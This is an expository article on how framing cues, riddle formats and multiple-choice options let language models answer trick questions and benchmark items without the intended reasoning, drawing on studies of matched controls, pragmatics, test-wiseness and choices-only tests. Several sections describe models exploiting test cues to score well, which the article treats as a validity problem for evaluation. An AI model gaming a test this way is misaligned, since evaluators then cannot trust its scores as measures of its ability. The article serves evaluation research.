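# Framing cues that let language models answer trick questions without reasoning

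## What trick questions test and how a cue can give away the answer

A trick question has an obvious answer that is wrong because of an ambiguity, an unstated condition or a common misconception. Teachers and psychologists use trick questions to find out whether a person works out an answer or settles for the first one that comes to mind. Researchers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way. But the way they ask a question can reveal that there is a trick, and sometimes what the trick is. A model may then answer correctly without the reasoning that the question is meant to test.

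In an old riddle, a cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible? The expected answer is that the horse is named Sunday. Changing the second "Sunday" in the riddle to "Monday" leaves the text looking the same, with the same question at the end, but there is no longer anything to explain, since Monday follows Sunday. A solver who looks for a trick in everything will still answer that the horse has an odd name. A test made up only of riddles would never show this failure, because the solver's answer to the original is correct.

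The edited version is a matched control question, which changes a trick question as little as possible to remove the trick and make the plain answer right. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty such pairs for *The Riddle Riddle*, including this one, and nine language models did much worse on the controls than on the riddles. Good controls are hard to write because the trick answer may still fit. The strict answer key for the Monday version accepts only the plain answer, but a more lenient key also accepts a horse named Sunday that leaves on a Monday, because nothing in the text rules it out. Another pair has a control that does rule out the trick answer. In the riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which works if they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The control changes the catch to four fish, so there must be four people, because three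 people with one fish each would leave a fish over.

People do not agree very well on what makes a question a trick. In *An Empirical Study on the Nature of Trick Test Questions*, Roberts (1993) asked students, and they gave most weight to the writer's intention and to the question having several correct answers. When the students then sorted statistics questions into trick and not-trick, they did only slightly better than chance. For testing models, it is more practical to go by the answer than by intention, since a question can mislead whether or not its author meant it to. The answer to the cowboy riddle depends on an ambiguity, and the answer to whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash depends on an unstated condition (the car has to get there too). The best-known collection of questions about misconceptions is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark, or standard test set, of 817 questions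 that some people would get wrong because of a false belief.

### Test formats and thinking

A cue is a feature of how a question or its options are presented that lets a test-taker predict the answer without doing the work the question is meant to test. Which cues a test can contain depends partly on its format. In a free-response test the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, while in a multiple-choice test it also sees a list of options and picks one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference formally. A free-response question Q has a set of correct answers, often a large one because the same answer can be paraphrased in many ways, and the model must produce one of them. A multiple-choice test supplies Q together with one correct answer *a* and wrong answers *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and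 the model only has to separate *a* from the rest. Test makers like multiple choice because a simple program can mark it, whereas a person or a second model has to compare each free response with a reference answer. Removing the options removes any cues they contain, but a free-response question such as the cowboy riddle can still have cues in its own wording.

The other setting that matters is thinking, in which a reasoning model writes a step-by-step text, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Some models let the user switch thinking off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a study of how models parse complicated sentences, one Claude model scored 18.0% on a set of hard questions with thinking off and 58.8% with it on. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models with thinking off,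 so their results may not carry over to the same models with thinking on.

Thinking doesn't necessarily make cues harmless, though. In one condition of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models could reason over the answer options alone, and the weakest reasoning model still scored higher than the best model without reasoning. A longer trace gives a model more room to work on both the problem and the options. The trace is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not proof, because the text may not match the computation behind the answer.

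### Three kinds of cue

**The implication that the answer is surprising.** Someone who knows nothing about fish can guess that the answer to "Do goldfish really forget everything after three seconds?" is no, because people seldom ask such a question, and seldom add "really", when the popular belief is true. This is a pragmatic inference, a conclusion that a listener draws from the way someone said or asked something, beyond its literal meaning. Ordinary conversation depends on such inferences. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), for example, models a respondent who infers the questioner's goal from the choice of question and picks an answer to suit that goal. In an exam, the same habit lets people answer without knowing the material. The inference can also be wrong. "Do goldfish really breathe through gills?" has the same form, but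 the answer is yes.

A puzzle's format can reveal that it is a trick question, as in this example: "A baker locks the door of a shop with empty shelves. By morning the shelves are full, and nobody has opened the door. How is this possible?" (The baker locked it from the inside and worked all night.) The short sentences, unnamed character and closing question are typical of riddles, so a solver who recognises them knows to look for a hidden assumption before thinking about the details. Replacing "empty" with "full" removes the puzzle but leaves the format unchanged.

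The structure or wording of the options can give away the answer, even when the question is hidden. If the options are "it turns red", "it goes red", "it becomes red" and "it stays the same colour", and only one can be right, it has to be the last, because the other three mean the same thing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a subtler case from a real test, a science question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that the other objects belong in a kitchen.

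These kinds of cue overlap. "How is this possible?" is part of the puzzle format, and it also implies that an ordinary explanation is not enough. A control that changes one word of the story keeps both cues, so a wrong answer to it does not show which one caused the error. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which features of their own riddles produce the effect.

### Right answers and wrong answers from the same cue

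A cue can lead a model to the right answer without reasoning, or to a wrong one. Which happens often depends only on whether the question contains a trick. If a solver looks for tricks, the puzzle format helps it when the baker's shelves are empty and misleads it when they are full.

Wrong answers are much easier to notice, because they look silly and people share them. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, a study of altered logic puzzles, mention the many screenshots on social media of models failing at basic logic. A right answer gives nobody a reason to look further. Suppose two solvers take a test of 100 trick questions. One reasons correctly about each question, and the other always finds the trick because the format gives it away. Both score 100. On 100 matched control questions, which have the same format but no trick, the first solver scores 100 again and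 the second scores zero, but a tester satisfied with the first result would never run the second test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, treat a correct answer to a trick question as ambiguous evidence because it is equally consistent with a model that has registered the hidden condition and one that habitually chooses the cautious option.

A model sometimes reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and checking only the final answer would miss this. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered a well-known puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, and the proof relies on a quantity that stays constant through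 every meeting. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the answer yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's model o1 answered yes, but only because it found that the constant quantity from the original proof no longer ruled the outcome out and concluded that the outcome must be possible, which does not follow.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call single steps of this sort "fortuitous correctness", where a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion. They made up less than 6% of the reasoning steps from five open models. This is only limited reassurance, because the figure includes only flaws that appear in the written text, and a model that takes its answer from a cue can write a sound justification afterwards.

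### Cue or memory

A model can also get a riddle right without reasoning if it has seen the riddle before. Famous riddles are widely available online with their solutions, so they are very likely in the training data. Remembering an answer helps with only that riddle, whereas a cue is a feature that many riddles share, so it works even on a new one. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which examines how models answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the options, therefore tests memorisation as a separate explanation from cues in the options.

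The distinction matters in practice because new questions stop a model from recalling memorized answers but don't remove the cues. It is also easy to miss, since a model that replies "the horse is named Sunday" to the Monday version may be following the puzzle format or reciting the answer to the original.

One way to separate memory of a puzzle's text from recognition of its format is to keep the logic and change the words. Malek and colleagues turned their easy chameleon question into one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. They did the same for 64 easy versions of famous puzzles, and all nine models compared scored higher on the reworded questions. The football question still reads like a brainteaser, so the improvement suggests that memory of the original text caused the errors more than the format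 did. To test memory directly, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They had also tried 60%, but that left little except the stock closing question, which a model could produce from exposure to other riddles.

### Whether a cue is present, usable or used

Claims that a model "exploits a cue" run together three findings that need different evidence.

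A test contains a cue if some feature goes with the right answers more often than chance would explain. A surface audit can show this without a large model, using a simple statistical classifier that tries to tell right answers from wrong ones by style alone. *Judging by the Cover* reports such an audit of HaluEval, a benchmark of true and made-up answers, and finds that in the question-answering part, the true answers can be identified mainly by their length. A trained language model can pick up less obvious patterns. Chandak and colleagues trained a small one, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. With the questions hidden, it chose correctly on 41% of the items it had not trained on, compared with 10% for guessing.

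Finding a cue proves much more than failing to find one. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) examined natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. For instance, given "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera" from the first sentence, the classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because people near cameras in the training examples tend to be smiling. A check of either sentence alone would have missed this pattern.

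A cue is usable by a model if the model can answer correctly from it with little else to go on. Which cues are usable varies with the model. The same Qwen3-4B, without the special training, scored 23% when given only the MMLU-Pro options, so it could not use much of the information in them. A correct answer with the question hidden also doesn't prove that the model used a shallow cue, because it may have recalled relevant facts or guessed the missing question, as Balepur and colleagues found in their models' traces.

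The only way to find out whether a model uses a cue when it sees the whole question is to test it on the whole question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, started with examples that a limited model had got right. This model either could not see the context or saw it but used only which words and short phrases occurred. They then edited the context so that the correct label changed, and left the sentence with the suspected cue as it was. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a description of a girl in a green field, but it follows once the field becomes the Sahara. A model that relied on the cue would keep its old answer. Their model, RoBERTa, gave the new correct answer at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the eighth. They concluded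 that success on part of the input is only a warning sign.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the idea to multiple choice. They collected pairs of questions that share the same two options but have opposite answers, so a model that uses only the options can do no better than chance. Twelve models kept nearly the same ranking on these 820 questions as on the original tests. This is decent evidence that no model owed its rank to the options, but all of them may have relied on the options to a similar degree, which would not change the ranking. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets than Srikanth and Rudinger did, and found that models with the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

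Matched control questions apply the same logic to trick questions. They remove the trick but keep the suspected cue, and the model sees the full question. If the model still gives the trick answer, something other than the trick produced it, whether a cue or a memory. By "right for the wrong reason," Li and colleagues mean only that a model answers correctly when the hidden condition is present but not when it is removed. They make no claim about what happens inside the model.

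## Why the way a question is asked carries information

A doctor who asks a patient with a head injury what day it is expects a plain answer and usually gets one. Quiz contestants hesitate when the host asks the same question, because quizzes rarely include questions that everyone can answer. The words are identical, so their suspicion must come from what they believe about the person asking.

### Relevance and the suspicion of a catch

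The standard account of such inferences comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observes that talk is usually a joint effort with a shared purpose, and that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle. Under it he lists more specific maxims, which say that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be clear, and "be relevant".

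Listeners use these maxims to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice calls such a conclusion a conversational implicature. A listener may grasp it at once, but it counts as an implicature only if the listener could also reach it by reasoning from the words, the maxims, the context and shared background knowledge.

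Grice's examples are mostly statements, but the same steps work for a question. Suppose a quiz host asks how long the Hundred Years' War lasted. The obvious answer is in the name, as the host knows everyone can see. If that answer were right, the question would not separate people who know some history from people who don't. The contestants have no reason to think the host has stopped trying to run a quiz, so the host must believe the obvious answer is wrong and must expect them to realise this. Even someone who has never learned any dates can therefore conclude that the war did not last a hundred years.

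This conclusion falls short of the full answer, which is 116 years. The same inference would have been enough if the host had asked, "Did the Hundred Years' War last a hundred years?" Such a cue therefore provides most of what is needed to answer a yes-or-no question, but in an open riddle it indicates only that there is something to look for.

Grice also explains why the suspicion can disappear. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a remark, as when a host says "this one is just to test the microphones." The context can also cancel it, as with the doctor's question, which has an obvious purpose from the start. When several explanations would make a remark relevant, what it implies is indefinite. For example, an easy question in a quiz may be a trick, a warm-up or a joke.

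People look for a hidden point in trivial remarks. *Why are you telling me this?* (Rees, Reksnes and Rohde, 2026) reports four studies with 777 participants, using sentences such as "The library walls are blue". Participants often took this to mean something more, for instance that the walls used to be a different colour. They did so more readily when the speaker knew the situation well and was not talkative. Both results fit Grice's account, since a talkative speaker needs no special reason to make a remark.

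### The inference in numbers

To judge how strongly to suspect a catch, a listener has to estimate two probabilities, which Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *This better be interesting*. The prior is the probability that something is true. The likelihood is the probability that a speaker would mention it if it were true. Unusual facts have a low prior, but people are more likely to mention them.

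Their experiments show that listeners distinguish the two. Participants read about a man called Liam and guessed whether he has 21 T-shirts, which is close to what people typically estimate, or 29. The 90 participants in the analysis preferred the lower number when they read what his neighbour *thinks*, but split evenly when they read what the neighbour *announced*. In a second experiment, 103 participants chose the higher number more often if the neighbour had mentioned the T-shirts unprompted than if someone had asked about them. The effect is modest, since even the unprompted remarks only produced an even split.

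The same reasoning applies to a person choosing what to ask. Let *p* be the share of candidate questions that have surprising answers, and let *r* be how many times as likely the asker is to choose one of those as to choose one with a plain answer. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a question has a surprising answer, given that someone asked it:

P(surprising | asked) = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

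In an invented example, a quiz-setter chooses from 1,000 questions, 100 with surprising answers and 900 with plain ones. The setter uses 8% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the quiz has 8 questions with surprising answers and 9 with plain ones. A question on the quiz therefore has about a 47% chance (8/17) of having a surprising answer, compared with 10% for the candidate questions.

| How many times as likely the asker is to choose a question with a surprising answer | Chance that the answer is surprising |
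|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 85% |

At a ratio of eight, the plain answer is still a slightly better bet for a contestant who knows nothing else. At nine, the two answers are equally likely, because the setter's preference exactly offsets the rarity of surprising answers. On a test that consists only of trick questions, the ratio is infinite, so a solver who recognises the test can be certain that the plain answer is wrong.

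An ordinary user with a practical need is at the other end of the scale. Someone who asks whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays wants medicine, and would ask whether or not the answer was surprising. The ratio is then about one, and the chance of a surprising answer stays at 10%. The ratio may be slightly higher in practice, because people sometimes ask when something seems odd, but a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance only to 14%.

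A language model often cannot tell whether a question comes from a quiz-setter or an ordinary user. If the two seem equally likely, the chance of a surprising answer is halfway between 47% for the quiz-setter and 10% for the ordinary user, or about 29%. A closing "How is this possible?" raises that chance because it makes the question more likely to have come from a quiz-setter.

Solvers should also take into account what they already know. Suppose a contestant at the quiz where the chance of a surprising answer is 47% half-remembers a fact that would be twenty times as likely to come to mind if the plain answer were right. The odds of a surprising answer then fall from 8:9 to 8:180, or a probability of about 4%. The asker's motives should therefore matter most to solvers who know the least. If the text of the question rules out the trick answer, the probability of that answer is zero whatever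 the ratio.

Wording can also make people suspect something unusual, and it may matter more than triviality. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) told participants, for example, that a woman had thanked her boss, and asked how likely she generally is to mean it. Some participants also read "She meant it", and others read "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Across 450 sets of events, the emphatic version of an ordinary event led people to conclude that it was unusual for that person, while the plain version suggested to them that it was common.

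This conflicts with *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022), which found that stating the obvious can be enough on its own to prompt an inference. For example, readers who learn that someone ate at a restaurant conclude that this person usually doesn't. Chi and colleagues suggest that the long backstories in those experiments, which mentioned what was typical, had prepared readers to draw the inference. If they are right, a trivial question by itself is a weak cue, and one with an emphatic word such as "really" is probably a stronger one.

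### How people respond to tests and riddles

Students have long used what they know about test-setters, a skill educational researchers call test-wiseness. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* reports that they also described it as logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

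*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* gives an example from medicine in which a question describes a drowsy, dehydrated 20-year-old and asks what a blood test would show. The five options are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium and a disturbance of the blood's acidity. Every patient's blood sugar is low, high or normal, so one of those three options must be true. If only one option can be right, a student who has never heard of diabetes can rule out low calcium and the acidity disturbance, improving the odds of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three.

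In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, Harvill (1985) measured test-wiseness with two tests of 24 multiple-choice questions. He wrote deliberate cues into the options, such as a correct option whose length gave it away or one that repeated a word from the question. The 39 medical students who took the tests at the start of their course averaged 64.1% and 65.7%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of this may reflect medical knowledge, since the questions had medical content and scores rose with course grades. But nursing and medical students also improved significantly after lessons in test-taking, which suggests that a good part of the score came from the cues.

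In real examinations the advantage looks smaller. Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, had panels of current and former teachers search Alberta's school-leaving examinations for cues. The most common cue was an absurd option that most students could rule out. In samples of 4,000 students, the average score on social studies questions was 68% with an absurd option and 64% without any cue. In chemistry the figures were 75% and 65%. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the gap may be because the ones with absurd options were easier. Tomkowicz and Rogers stress that test-wiseness works best together with partial knowledge, because a student has to know enough to recognise an option as absurd.

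Expectations about whoever wrote a question can also lead people to wrong answers. In a well-known arithmetic problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. Many primary-school pupils add the numbers and answer 36. In their experience, a problem in a maths lesson always has an answer that can be calculated from the numbers in the text. We can't tell from the answer alone whether a pupil used this experience to make a sensible guess about what the teacher wanted or just added the numbers without thinking.

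The Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, raises a similar problem. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. They probably miss the slip, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question that the asker meant. Some evidence for this comes from Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Simplest Questions Sometimes Seem Like They're ...*, which reports that far fewer people make the mistake when the question is in handwriting that is hard to read. Bad handwriting makes people read more carefully, but it does not change what the asker meant.

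Even young children can learn that a question needs an unusual reading. In *Stumped! Learning to think outside the box in 3-7-year old children*, Chu, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025) gave nine riddles to 172 children. In one, a man drops a bucket onto a carpet and no water spills, because the bucket was empty. The riddles came in three groups: containers that are empty or hold something unexpected, people whose sex the listener wrongly assumes, and scenes that seem to take place in the dark but happen in daylight. A cartoon animal told each riddle, asked "How can that be?" and gave the solution after the child responded.

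Only 8.2% of the children found the intended solution to their first riddle. Within a group, the success rate rose from 10.5% on the first riddle to 25.5% on the third. The children may just have been reusing the previous solution, especially in the group where "it was daytime" solves every riddle. The first riddle of each new group is a better measure, because the previous solutions no longer work. On those riddles, the success rate rose from 7.6% in the first group to 9.1% in the second and 14.4% in the third.

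Chu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that children learn to abandon a wrong picture of the situation and look for another. The children may also have learned that the animals' questions always have a catch. A few ordinary questions among the riddles would have helped to separate these explanations, since a child who had only learned to expect a catch would look for one there too. The share of children who gave no answer also fell during the session, so part of the gain may have come from greater confidence.

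### Whether language models draw such inferences

Language models draw some pragmatic inferences, but less consistently than people do. Chi and colleagues repeated their experiment with 28 combinations of model and method. People had lowered their estimates for ordinary events after "hey, guess what" and raised them for unusual ones. Only six of the 28 combinations showed both effects, and four of those used larger models with step-by-step reasoning. One obstacle was that most of the models' judgments about which events are ordinary differed from people's. If a model doesn't classify a remark as trivial, it lacks the cue for inferring why someone made it.

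The effect of thinking depends on the kind of inference. From "some students passed", people usually conclude that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said so. Logically, though, the statement is still true if everyone passed. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues tested how the amount of thinking affects whether reasoning models draw this conclusion and the similar one from "or" to "not both". Thinking made 30 of 40 open models read at least one of the two words more literally. GPT-5 also read both words more literally at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

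Kou and colleagues also cut off the reasoning trace at various points and made the model answer from what it had so far. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all", the everyday reading, on 35.8% of items with an empty trace. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to 1.1% by the end. In about two thirds of the traces, the model would have given the everyday reading at some early point but finished with the literal one. But four of the open models became less literal with thinking, and whether Claude models became more or less literal depended on the answer format.

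Thinking tended to improve inferences that depend on the situation. For example, "I wore gloves" means no when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?", but not in general. On one collection of indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. Suspecting a catch in a quiz question is more like this than like interpreting "some", because it depends on who is asking and why. So it isn't safe to assume that more thinking makes a model take trick questions at face value. It may even make the model better at guessing what the setter wants. This is an extrapolation, because Kou and colleagues tested how models interpret remarks, not how they answer quizzes.

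### Whether following a cue is a mistake

A solver who follows a cue is arguably doing nothing wrong. If a setter's choice of question depends on the answer, the choice is evidence about the answer, and a solver who ignores it will be right less often. In the quiz example, the contestant who moves from 10% to 47% has reasoned correctly. Grice hoped to show that the habits behind such inferences are reasonable as well as common, because anyone who wants to give and receive information has an interest in them, but he was not certain that he could.

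People who hear "Could you close the door?" usually close it rather than say yes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). A chatbot that could not infer a request's purpose from its wording would be tiresome to use. If a test contains cues, the fault seems to lie with its writer. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found that seventh-graders were quite good at using accidental clues to find the right answers, while their teachers seemed unaware of providing any.

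Even when such a guess is rational, it is a problem for the test, because a score is meant to support a conclusion about something other than the test. A contestant who works out that the Hundred Years' War did not last a hundred years from the fact that the host is asking has not shown any knowledge of history. Vanchu, in *Test-wiseness*, a thesis on school examinations in British Columbia, calls test-wiseness an unwanted source of variation that can inflate scores and so invalidate results. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* describes the correct answers that cues produce as false positives, by analogy with a medical test that detects a disease in a healthy person.

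A solver that relies on how a test's questions were chosen can do well on the test and still fail with ordinary users. For example, a solver might know no history and always give the surprising answer to yes-or-no questions. It would score 85% if the test setter were fifty times as likely to pick a question when its answer is surprising, but only 10% with ordinary users, whose questions have surprising answers 10% of the time.

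The argument from rationality shows that using a cue is not in itself a failure of reasoning, but it covers only solvers who judge the asker correctly and still pay attention to the question. It does not cover a solver who gives the trick answer to the four-fish control, because that answer is wrong whatever the solver believes about the asker. The reply shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of knowledge when a cue would have produced it anyway. It does not show that the solver lacks the knowledge, since a historian would notice the cue too. The reply also does not apply to tests of whether a model understands what people mean by their questions, because those tests are meant to measure the inference from cue to meaning.

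The two arguments also suggest a way to tell a rational guess from a habit. A solver that suspects a catch because of who is asking should become less suspicious when it learns that the asker has a practical need. In the example, its estimate of the chance of a catch should fall from 47% to about 10%. If its answers stay the same, it is not reasoning about the asker.

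## Tests that hide the question and show only the answer options

To check whether the options of a multiple-choice question give away the answer, researchers hide the question and have a language model choose from the options alone. This is a partial-input test, which withholds a part of each item that should be necessary and measures whether the model still does better than guessing. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Some studies use a slightly stricter standard, the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. If a model clearly beats these baselines without the questions, either the options contain information about which of them is right or the model has memorized the test.

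Partial-input tests became common in 2018 in research on natural language inference. For two of the largest datasets, paid workers had read a first sentence and written a second to fit each label (implied, contradicted or neither). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It labelled 67% of one dataset correctly and about 53% of the other, while always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline) would have scored about 35% on each. Words such as "nobody" were a sign of contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many of the first sentences described photographs of dogs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. Both groups had to train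 their classifiers on thousands of examples. In 2024, *Artifacts or Abduction* reported a similar effect in general language models that had only 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. Given only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, four models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points.

### Where a choices-only score can come from

Choices-only accuracy is how often a model picks the right option when it sees the options but not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* includes three experiments on what produces it.

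One experiment tested whether models had memorised the answers. The models saw the question with four blank options, with the correct answer repeated four times, or with no options at all, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. None did much better than the majority baseline, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the letters. But a model might recognise a familiar set of options and recall the question that goes with them, and these prompts could not detect that.

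In another experiment, the models saw one option at a time and judged whether it was true or false. A model that accepted two options, one correct, received half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On two of the benchmarks, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options, not just recognising that some answers sound right.

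In the third benchmark, HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. T5, a small model trained on the options alone, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. This suggests that a model can learn patterns from the HellaSwag dataset itself, while success on ARC requires knowledge from a model's general training.

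Finally, the models guessed the missing question and then answered their own guess. A person checked 100 of LLaMA-2's guesses for ARC. In 28 cases the guess had the same meaning as the original question, in 57 it was a different question that at least one option answered, and in 15 no option answered it. When the person answered the guessed questions, the matching ones always led to the right option. The different ones did so only 29.3% of the time, little better than chance, so almost all the benefit came from the 28 matches.

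### Reasoning models without the question

Balepur and colleagues ran the test on 12 newer models in October 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 questions from each of the ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA benchmarks. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in 285 subjects. The models answered with and without the question, and in each case with and without step-by-step reasoning.

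Every model scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, about the score of a student who knew the answers to 41% of four-option questions and guessed the rest.

Reasoning helped less when the question was missing. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, it significantly improved accuracy in 15 with only the options and in 25 with the full question, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 27 for the full question). Making the models reason for longer had little effect. GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy rose slightly as its traces grew, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote significantly longer traces without becoming significantly more accurate. Longer reasoning also had little effect when the models could see the question, so the result may reflect these benchmarks more than guessing from options.

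Some of the gain from reasoning may also come from the instructions. The prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary", which invites them to look for cues. As a check, Balepur and colleagues ran six of the models again with a standard multiple-choice prompt and concluded that the prompts made little difference. This is roughly true of the overall level, but not of the benefit from reasoning. These are the choices-only scores on ARC:

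| Model | Study's prompt, no reasoning | Study's prompt, reasoning | Standard prompt, no reasoning | Standard prompt, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 42.6% | 42.0% |
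| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 45.9% |

Averaged over the six models, reasoning raised scores by 2.7 points with the study's prompt and lowered them by 0.9 with the standard one. These are single runs, so the differences for individual models may be noise. Still, reasoning seems to help models exploit the answer options mainly when they are asked to.

The scores do not depend on forcing the models to choose. When Balepur and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option, accuracy on ARC and MMLU never fell by as much as five points, and sometimes rose.

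### Strategies in the reasoning traces

To find out how the models chose their answers, one researcher read 180 choices-only traces from ARC, split equally among Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen model. Some traces led to right answers and others to wrong ones. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

The traces contained five strategies. Models recalled facts about an option, for example that all living things "need energy to survive". They ruled out options that were false in themselves, such as one in which rabbits eat mice. They noted properties that several options shared, and they guessed the hidden question. They also used shallow cues unrelated to the subject. For example, a model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest".

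One set of options was oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It rated a question about renewable resources as more likely in a school test, and chose trees.

When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. Some difference is inevitable, because a model that answers the wrong question will usually pick the wrong option. The high match rates for correct answers are more informative, because they mean that few correct answers came from a bad guess followed by luck. None of the guesses repeated the original wording, but some of the matches may still come from memory, since Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models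 had seen the questions in training.

Merely trying to guess the question made no difference to the chance of success. In a statistical analysis of the ARC traces, only the use of shallow cues was clearly associated with the outcome, with roughly half the odds of a right answer. On MMLU, no strategy had a clear effect. Judging by the written traces, then, shallow cues are probably not the main source of the models' success on these two benchmarks. The traces passed some basic checks. For instance, another model could usually identify the chosen option from the trace.

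Shallow cues sometimes work. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine in the exothermic-reaction question because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct because burning gas gives off heat, but which belongs in a kitchen like the other three. Gemini again looked for the odd one out and wrongly chose the glass bottle, because the other objects heat or preserve things.

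Gemini used the same method in both versions, picking the option that stood out. Almost any list has such an option, and the edit only meant that it was no longer the correct one. The demonstration is neat but small. It involves one model and one question, and a random guesser would fail the edited version three times out of four anyway.

### Whether success without the question is a flaw

Researchers have often treated high choices-only accuracy as a sign that a test is faulty or that the models are cheating, but Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that rules out false statements or reconstructs the question is using skills the test is meant to measure, or even more demanding ones. Poliak and colleagues similarly wrote in 2018 that a system that ignores half its input may be using world knowledge, which might be justifiable as part of understanding language, or accidental regularities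 in the data, which are harder to defend.

The argument is convincing when the options themselves contain the knowledge the test measures. If only one of four statements about food chains is true, a student who picks it knows something about food chains, even without seeing the question. The argument is less convincing when a model has to reconstruct the question. To choose trees, the model had to know that trees are renewable, but it also relied on test-wiseness, a sense of what teachers like to ask.

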